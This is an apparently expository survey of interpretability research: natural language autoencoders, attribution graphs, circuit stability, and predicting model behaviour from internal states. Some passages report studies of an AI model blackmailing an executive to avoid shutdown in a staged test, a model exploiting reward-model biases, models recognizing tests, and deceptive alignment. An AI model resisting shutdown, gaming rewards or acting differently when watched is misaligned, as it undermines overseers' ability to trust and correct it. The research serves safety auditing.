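Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in whole sentences, which removes the restriction to single tokens. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced them in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take an activation $h$ from one layer of the model under study and scale it to length one.
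2. Insert it into the prompt of the verbalizer, a copy of the model, in place of one token's embedding. The verbalizer writes a description.
3. Give only this description to the reconstructor, a copy of the model's lower layers, which produces an estimate $\hat{h}$.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that make it small.

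Suppose $h$ is (0.6, 0.8). A description that leads to the estimate (0.5, 0.9) has an error of 0.02, and one that leads to (0.9, 0.4) has an error of 0.25, so the verbalizer learns to produce descriptions like the first. The reward does not require the description to be true or readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from readable text. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced that share only slightly, so the descriptions probably did not rely on a hidden code.

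The reconstruction error measures how much of the activation a description captures, not how much of the activation the later layers use. To test for an effect on the output, the researchers edited descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse. They then reconstructed activations from both versions and steered the model along the difference, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

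That edit may only have promoted the word "mouse". In a second experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered along the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, although the edit did not mention which number to give. The behaviour itself was fragile, and the team did not see it again in the public version of the model.

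### Finding causes and suspicions

The descriptions have been most useful for suggesting what to investigate. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the answer began, and read as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

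Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the method on a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score answers during training. One such bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. AI agents had to find the motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits. The paper reports that, without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method's descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the pretraining data, because these agents quickly found the documents about the biases. The choice of layer also mattered. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases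 but not the exploitation of reward models.

Another use is to check whether a model recognizes a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reports signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive coding and 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description suggesting that the model recognized a test, so these percentages do not measure how strongly a model suspects one. But they changed as expected when the researchers intervened. Making prompts more realistic tended to lower them, and steering the model towards representations of being tested raised them.

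The Jacobian lens provided some evidence that recognizing a scenario as staged affects a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0. It also described the scenario as a test in only 3% of runs, down from 71%, but this is weaker evidence that its recognition changed, because the edit also makes words like "fake" harder for the model to write.

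### Invented content

Descriptions often contain false details. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text, and such errors did not become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general topic were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more reliable. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge whether a particular claim was true. All these checks compare a description with the text, which is not possible for a claim that the model is planning something or suspects a test.

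A verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) found that common tests of earlier verbalizers could be passed without access to the activations, and that the descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on the five tests they used to track their descriptions during training.

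The experiment with Haiku 3.5 has the same ambiguity. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study that described the biases, and its descriptions sometimes named this study. These mentions are useful to an auditor whether they come from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights, because the altered model has the same knowledge. But they do not show that the activation at that token contained the information, or that the model used it when it added chocolate to a recipe. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5 would help show where the information came from. If it still mentioned the study, the mention would have come from the verbalizer.

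## Whether an explanation found on some inputs holds on others

An explanation that is correct for one input may fail on another, because a network can compute the same output in different ways. Suppose a logit margin is $\max(h_1, h_2)$. When $(h_1, h_2) = (5, 1)$, the margin is 5 and small changes to $h_2$ don't affect it. When $(h_1, h_2) = (1, 5)$, the margin is still 5, but small changes to $h_1$ don't affect it. Someone who studied only the first input would conclude that the network ignores $h_2$, but this holds only while $h_1$ is larger.

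Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a similar pattern in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but each feature they examined was active on only some of them. The model may produce "during" through several mechanisms, but the method may also have split one mechanism into many features, since larger feature dictionaries produced less general features.

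### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model produced one token on one prompt. The chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin came from such a graph. Building one takes four steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has many features, of which few are active at a time. But its features predict what the MLPs will output, at their own layer and at every later one.
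2. Run the original model on the prompt. Copy its attention patterns and normalization factors into the replacement model, and add an error term wherever the features predict an MLP's output wrongly. On this prompt, the corrected replacement has exactly the same logits as the original.
3. Draw a node for each active feature, each input token, each error term and each likely output token, and connect them with weighted edges.
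4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

In symbols, the transcoder computes feature strengths $a^\ell$ from the residual stream $x^\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and estimates that layer's MLP output as $\hat{y}^\ell$:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

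$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which the target's input rises per unit of the source. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a target's input is simply the sum of its incoming edges. If a Dallas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a Texas feature, it contributes 2. If everything else contributes −0.5, the Texas feature's input is 1.5.

The error terms correct for a large difference between the replacement model and the original. Without them, and with attention left to run normally, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model had the same top token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. This test was harder than average because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and further reduces the amount of behaviour explained,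 by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, and researchers sort these into groups by hand.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers check it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku showed separate routes for the sum's approximate size and for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but Haiku answered 91.

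More systematic checks had mixed results. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, its effects in the replacement model and the original model pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

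Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight on a quarter of their prompts, and that quarter is also a selected sample. They call their published cases existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts. For example, Haiku sometimes picks a rhyme word before it writes the line, but they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either Haiku did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the planned words. Other researchers can now look for such cases in open models with the software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

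### Why a graph covers only one prompt

The error terms and attention patterns in a graph come from one run of the model. Changing a word in the prompt can change both, so a new prompt needs a new graph.

Copying the attention patterns also leaves out the reasons for them, which can be the most interesting part. When Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for the text after "(B)" but did not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. By default, graphs also omit inactive features, even when the behaviour depends on their being inactive. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which features for well-known people suppress. Comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin revealed this suppression, which a graph of either prompt alone would not have shown.

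A model's behaviour is especially hard to explain on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so they could not identify what triggered the refusal. An explanation that works on ordinary text most needs checking on inputs like this one, where the method does worst.

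The weights between features are the same on every prompt, so they might provide a more general map. The difficulty is that features that are never active together can still have large weights between them. To remove these misleading connections, the team rescaled each weight $V_{ij}$ by how strongly the two features are active together in a sample of text:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

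If two features are never active together in the sample, the adjusted weight between them is zero, however large the original weight. This made the map easier to interpret, but it also made the map depend on the sample. If an unfamiliar input activated both features, the map would omit a connection that matters. The approach is safer when researchers can list all of a task's inputs. For example, across all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, most connections between the features involved made sense.

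### Re-testing circuits on altered prompts

Many studies look for one circuit that explains a whole task. They score every connection, or edge, between components by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. This procedure returns a single circuit even if the model uses several mechanisms.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens in that case. They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the full model $G$ by its faithfulness,

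$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the average logit margin and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all. To compare the edges $E_1$ and $E_2$ of two circuits, they used the Jaccard index,

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

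Two circuits with 100 edges each, 50 of them shared, have 150 different edges between them and a Jaccard index of 0.33.

One of their tasks was addition. Another was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and must say what box D contains. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B on each task and on an equal mixture of the two:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
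|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture does well on both tasks, although neither of the separate circuits works on the other task. Of its edges, 98% also occur in at least one of the separate circuits. It therefore appears to be two mechanisms combined, which can't be inferred from its faithfulness.

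The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the sentence structure or the subject matter. They tested whether the circuit found on one variant was as faithful on a second variant as the circuit found on the second variant itself. Across three models, 43 of the 136 pairs of variants passed in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but 0.27 on the eighth.

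These totals depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, whereas all nine pairs for continuing a repeated sequence passed in both directions. A circuit failed if its shortfall was larger than sampling noise, so some failures may be small. The overlap between circuits predicted the result poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that passed both ways, 0.55 for pairs that passed one way, and 0.45 for pairs that passed neither.

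Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper division in GPT-2 small. They looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in which the model had to choose a singular or plural verb after a phrase like "The book on the table". The prompts' templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They argue that finding one circuit for every phrasing of a task may be infeasible, since the possible phrasings are unlimited.

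That is a broad conclusion to draw from two small models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports much more stable circuits in larger models, for tasks in which the model rates text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuits found before and after rewording one task's instruction had a Jaccard index of about 0.75. Circuits from two halves of the same data had an index of 0.65 to 0.70, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample of prompts would. However, the rewording was mild, because it kept the labels that mark each part of the prompt.

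Circuits vary even when the type of prompt stays the same, so without the comparison between two halves of the data, a low overlap could just be noise. Scores for single prompts can also mislead, because a small error changes the faithfulness a lot when the full model's margin barely rises. Suppose the full model's margin rises by 4.0 on one prompt and the circuit's by 3.8, for a faithfulness of 0.95. On another prompt, the full model's margin rises by 0.1 and the circuit's by 0.3. The error is again 0.2, but the faithfulness is now 3. Wu and colleagues attribute most of the extreme scores on single prompts to this effect and not to defects in the circuits.

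### Features with unstable meanings and effects

Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it most, but which texts those are depends on the data set. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and others described a resulting illusion in BERT, where the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron seemed to share one simple concept, but those from another data set seemed to share a different one. They attributed this partly to common text data sets covering only a narrow range of possible sentences, and recommended checking interpretations on several data sets.

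Simplified models have a similar weakness. In 2023, Dan Friedman, Andrew Lampinen and others trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified their internal representations with methods like clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals well on inputs like those in training but less well on new kinds of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues likewise warn that their own replacement model could reproduce every activation perfectly on its training data and still have learned a different function, which would become apparent only on other inputs.

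A feature's effects can also vary when its meaning seems clear. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same autoencoder feature from the middle of Gemma 2 2B in up to 64 contexts. They recorded the resulting change in all the logits and rescaled it to a vector $v_i$ of length one, then averaged the similarity over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

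$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if the removal always changes the logits in the same direction, and −1 for two contexts where it has opposite effects. Further tests checked for more complex patterns, such as effects that vary along only a few directions.

The model needed some of the features to recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 with enough data, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction, and about 19% had effects along a few directions. Another 239 features were active during tasks that depend on the prompt, such as finding an earlier phrase and copying the word after it. Three of these changed the logits in one consistent direction, and three had effects along a few directions.

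The second group still mattered to the model's behaviour. In one case, removing nine of its features together lowered accuracy on a task from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. A feature that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another should affect different logits each time. Its effects can therefore be scattered even if its role stays the same, but nobody can use it to push the output in one fixed direction. The results come from one layer of a small model, and more than half of the features in each group fit none of the patterns the team had defined.

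### The argument for starting with behaviour

If circuits and features depend this much on context, perhaps research should begin with what models do across contexts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, make this argument against one way of pursuing propositional interpretability. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses that term for explaining AI systems in terms of attitudes such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Supporters of this programme often look for an internal state that plays the role of a belief, for example by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones.

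Friedman and Duede object that such a state might not be a belief. A lawyer, for example, can accept a client's innocence for the length of a trial without believing it. Belief and acceptance both guide action and have to fit with the person's other commitments. They differ when circumstances change, because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Training a probe on true and false sentences does not vary the stakes, so the probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance.

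They propose testing models across what they call ecological contexts. For a language model, these differ in its training, its standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They cite experiments by Geng and others in which models debated or read about an issue such as banning single-use plastics. The models' stated opinions and their choices, such as which kind of cutlery to use, shifted as the conversation grew.

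The tests should also be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, meaning that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail them. For the hypothesis that the YES/NO network introduced at the beginning uses the correct answer in $h_2$, a severe test needs prompts with misleading hints, because a network that merely follows hints gets those prompts wrong.

The argument has a precedent in neuroscience. In 2017, John Krakauer and others criticized their field for concentrating on neural circuits at the expense of behaviour. As Friedman and Duede recount, Krakauer's group argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. The group also cited research on a fish that senses its surroundings with an electric field and adjusts the field to avoid interference from other fish. Researchers had studied this response with signals that covered the whole fish.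 By watching fish hunt, they learned that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied such signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

Also in 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated a 1970s microprocessor running three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, with complete access to its internal states. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is a transistor for Donkey Kong. Knowing which games depend on a transistor is little help in working out its function. The experiment closely resembles ablation in a language model, where researchers also have full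 access to the internal states and test a small number of behaviours.

Friedman and Duede want researchers to keep internal methods but stop treating them as the main source of answers. They accept that a model's behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and welcome the slower progress this implies. But this means behavioural tests have the same problem that Friedman and Duede find in probes, since no set of tests covers every context.

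### Mechanisms that agree on every tested input

Behavioural tests also cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answer on every input tested. Geiger and colleagues describe two models of the task with two pairs of objects. One computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The other also computes whether the first pair matches, but it computes its final answer directly from all four objects without using that result.

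The two models agree on every possible input, so no behavioural test can separate them. They can be separated by an intervention that reverses the judgment of the first pair, which changes only the first model's answer. This is why causal abstraction requires an algorithm and a network to match under interventions as well as in their ordinary outputs.

If two mechanisms give the same outputs on all possible inputs, the difference between them matters only to someone who wants to edit or retrain the network. But tests cover a tiny share of possible inputs, and mechanisms that match on those may differ on others. The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. Barez and colleagues argue that standard safety measures based on behaviour, such as training on human feedback and searching for harmful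 outputs, are not robust to it. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model might change its behaviour when it detects that someone is observing it.

Internal methods can also miss a mechanism that is inactive on all the tested prompts, because it will not appear in an attribution graph. Interventions can reveal some mechanisms that the test inputs do not. In the network with the margin $\max(h_1, h_2)$, raising $h_2$ to 6 on the activation (5, 1) shows that $h_2$ can also determine the margin, even if $h_1$ is larger on every test input. Researchers can then search for a real input that makes $h_2$ that large and check how the network behaves on it.

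## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from internal states

Someone who understands how a network does a task should be able to predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. This is a demanding test, because it is easy to fit an explanation to known outputs. Interpretability researchers usually predict how a network responds to a change in its activations, and rarely how it responds to a new kind of input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare the goal to the tolerances of an engineered instrument, which specify where it may fail.

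Two studies have tried to predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs from its internal states, and they differ on whether this requires features that cause the behaviour. In one, the best predictors were internal features that the model uses to produce its answers. In the other, some features predicted which rule a model would follow, even though removing them did not weaken the model's use of that rule.

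### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to a new question was right, without knowing the right answer. They chose tasks for which earlier research had proposed an algorithm. In indirect object identification, for example, the algorithm's key variable is whether the name that occurs only once comes first or second in the sentence.

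Their assumption is that a model which reliably gets a task right computes such a variable and uses it. If the model computes the variable in the usual way on an unusual question, its answer is probably right. Counterfactual simulation checks this as follows:

1. Collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the part of the activation that carries the variable.
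2. Run the model on the new question. Record its answer and this part of the activation.
3. Work out which value of the variable fits the answer.
4. Insert the recorded part into the model's runs on $k$ familiar questions. In each run, check whether the output $\hat{y}_i$ matches the answer $y_i$ that the algorithm gives for that value.

The score is the share of matches:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}_i = y_i\big]$$

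Suppose the new sentence is about the poets Du Fu and Wang Wei, with their names in Chinese characters. Du Fu gives something away, and the model answers with the second name, "Wang Wei". Inserting the activation recorded from this sentence into a sentence about Mary and John should make the model answer "John". If the model gives the second name in nine of ten familiar sentences, the score is 0.9. If it does so in only four, it may have arrived at "Wang Wei" in some other way, which is a reason to distrust the answer.

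Value probing is a cheaper method that uses the same part of the activation. It trains a linear classifier to recognize the variable's value on familiar questions, then takes the probability of the most likely value as the score:

$$\text{score} = \max_i\, p_i(x)$$

For a question about which country a city is in, probabilities of 0.95 for Japan and 0.05 for China give a score of 0.95. Probabilities of 0.4 for Japan, 0.35 for China and 0.25 for Italy give 0.4, which suggests the model does not clearly represent one country. The score measures how clear the value is, so it can be high even when the model represents the wrong country.

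### Five tasks under ten shifts

The main tests used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompts:

| Task | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|
| Output the name that occurs once | Chinese names; reworded question |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | Different language; different worked examples |
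| Answer multiple-choice exam questions (the MMLU benchmark) | Different option labels; a fifth option that reads "The correct answer is A" |
| Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question |

Huang and colleagues chose changes that kept the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Rewording the name question, for instance, lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

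They compared their methods with the probability the model gave to its own output, and with a linear probe trained on right and wrong answers. The table gives some of the AUROCs:

| Questions | Output confidence | Probe at the last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
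| Prices, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| MMLU, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On the price questions, the probe was the better method until the currency changed, which shows why tests on familiar inputs are not enough. On the reworded name question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.444, slightly worse than guessing.

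Part of the gain comes from reading the right activations. The same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.806 on Chinese names when trained on the activations that carry the position of the name, compared with 0.607 when trained on those at the last prompt token. Simulation reached 0.997 on the same questions, so inserting the activation into other runs also improved prediction considerably. Value probing usually did worse than the other causal methods, with an AUROC of 0.611 on Chinese names.

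The AUROC also depends on how outputs are compared in step 4. For prices in a different currency, it was 0.856 when the team extracted a yes or no from each output. When they used the probabilities of the first 98 output tokens instead, it was 0.624, no better than output confidence.

Huang and colleagues report that causal methods did not outperform output confidence on MMLU. This was clearest on the familiar questions, while simulation did slightly better with the misleading fifth option. MMLU covers 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra, and the proposed algorithm describes how the model picks the position of an option but not how it works out which option is correct.

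Simulation therefore requires knowing at least part of the algorithm. It also requires a way to interpret free-text outputs and many pairs of correctly answered questions to find the variable. It doesn't require examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect when a model rarely fails. The model must generate $k$ extra outputs for each score, and the team did not try the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the compute required.

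This is prediction in a limited sense, because the model has already processed and answered the new question. The method can flag an answer as doubtful, but it can't predict how well the model will handle a new currency before anyone tries it.

The activations that worked best under interchange interventions generally also predicted correctness best. But some activations in early layers had strong causal effects and predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

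### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li and colleagues tried to forecast what models would do on a new kind of input using only their activations on familiar inputs. They trained small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$. A model could learn either of two rules:

- **Counting:** accept the string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
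- **Nesting:** accept it if $o(n) = c(n)$ and also $o(j) \geq c(j)$ at every position, so that no bracket closes before it opens.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | accept | accept | Training |
| `()))()` | reject | reject | Training |
| `())(()` | accept | reject | Testing on new inputs |

The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. The team trained 270 classifiers with one to three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the random seed and the weight decay (a penalty that shrinks weights during training). All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

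On strings like the one in the last row, 66 of the 270 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three rejected them all. Li and colleagues call rule-following categorical because the models form clusters, but the nesting rule only approximately describes most models in the nesting cluster.

To forecast the rule, the researchers looked at attention from the token that marks the end of the string, where the classifier produces its output. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(()`, only the third bracket is a violation. An attention head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates its attention to violations from its attention to all other positions. For example, a head tracks the violation in this string if it puts 0.5 of its attention on the third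 bracket and 0.1 on each of the others. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it tracked violations on at least 80% of the relevant familiar strings.

Of the two- and three-layer models with a hierarchical head, 96% went on to reject more than half of the new strings. These made up 68% of all the models that did so, which means many models learned something like the nesting rule without a detectable hierarchical head.

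On held-out models, the training settings (number of layers, number of heads and weight decay) predicted membership of the nesting cluster with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the presence of a hierarchical attention head. The attention heads were the better predictor when the held-out models had a combination of depth and weight decay that was absent from the data used for fitting, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.54 for the training settings, which is close to guessing.

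The team also trained a classifier on general attention statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position a head attends to. Its AUROCs in the two tests were 0.88 and 0.75, slightly higher than those of the hierarchical heads. The forecast therefore did not depend on interpreting any head as a detector of violations, although that interpretation suggested which models would nest.

The researchers repeated the study with 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" They give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

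On familiar sentences, 59 of the 79 models had an early head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary. Of these 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary in the new sentences, and that 76% made up 85% of all the models that did so. Therefore, about 53 of the 79 models mostly moved the main auxiliary. Predicting this behaviour for every model would have been right about 67% of the time, and predicting it only for models with such a head would have been slightly better, at about 72%.

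### Predictive heads and a dormant rule

To find out whether the bracket models relied on their hierarchical heads, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. The effect depended on the type of head:

- Violation-detecting heads always favour violations. Models with these heads rejected fewer of the new strings after the ablation, as one would expect if the heads help to carry out the nesting rule.
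- Sign-matching heads favour violations only if the string's last position is one, and otherwise favour the other positions. Models with these heads rejected more of the new strings after the ablation, which means that the heads had been suppressing the nesting rule.

Both types of head predicted the nesting rule. Ablating one head at a time or replacing attention with its average produced the same pattern.

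This result is less striking because, for this comparison, the team sorted heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas the forecast used their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the team sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. So the heads that suppress the rule are not quite the same as those used in the forecast.

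The language models are a simpler example of prediction without a demonstrated cause. Ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the models' preference for the hierarchical rule by less than one percentage point on average. Other heads might have compensated, so the ablated heads may still play a role in the intact models.

Ablation lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but substantially changed their behaviour on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers who run a causal test only on familiar inputs could therefore dismiss a mechanism that matters on new ones.

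Some models also followed a rule on new strings that they did not follow on familiar ones. Of the 30 one-layer classifiers trained without weight decay, 18 accepted new strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected all others. This rule would be only 75% accurate on the training data, because it would accept all the valid strings but also half of the invalid ones. These classifiers were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so something else must have determined their answers on those strings.

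Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is a vestigial circuit, one that was useful early in training but that the model later learned to suppress on familiar inputs. Many other one-layer models seemed to pass through a stage of using the same shortcut, and it never persisted in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unneeded weights. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the circuit from behaviour and did not locate it in the weights. If they are right, a mechanism can have no visible effect in any ordinary test and still determine the model's behaviour on unusual inputs.

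### Must a predictive feature be a cause?

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. Li and colleagues disagree, and connect the dispute to an old debate in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a good theory, such as quarks or gravity, refer to things that exist and act on the world, while instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict observations, whether or not its concepts refer to anything real.

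A realist about neural networks wants the proposed mechanism to exist in the network and produce the output, and tests this by intervening on it. An instrumentalist accepts any interpretation that predicts the output. Li and colleagues take the second position and point out that other sciences often work with correlations. Geneticists, for example, have linked red hair to differences in tolerance of painkillers, although nobody would expect dyeing a person's hair to change their tolerance.

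A realist can object that correlations may fail to hold when conditions change, which is when people need predictions. The probe for price questions failed as soon as the currency changed. An instrumentalist can reply that causal findings may also fail to hold, as the findings from ablating the bracket models did.

Both studies' results can be right because they concern different correlations. Huang and colleagues studied one model on many inputs. If a feature has no influence on the model's answer, a new kind of input can easily change the feature without changing the answer, or the answer without changing the feature. Li and colleagues compared many models. Training that produces the nesting rule may also tend to produce hierarchical heads, so the heads can be a useful sign of the rule even in a model that doesn't use them. The sign may fail for models trained differently, and checking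 its reliability took hundreds of models whose behaviour on the new inputs was known, a collection that developers of large language models do not have.

We can therefore predict behaviour from an internal state that doesn't cause it, but we need some reason to expect the correlation to continue. Knowing the correlation isn't enough to change the behaviour reliably. Amplifying every head that predicts the nesting rule, for example, might weaken the rule rather than strengthen it.

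### Proofs built from explanations

Forecasts like these can succeed on every test and still fail on an untested input, but a proof can cover every input in a specified set. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of small transformers to prove how accurate the transformers are. Each of the 151 main models reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

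There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this approach quickly becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A compact proof instead computes a number $b$ from the weights, together with a mathematical argument that

$$b \leq \text{accuracy}$$

for any weights of that architecture. The less computation $b$ requires, the shorter the proof.

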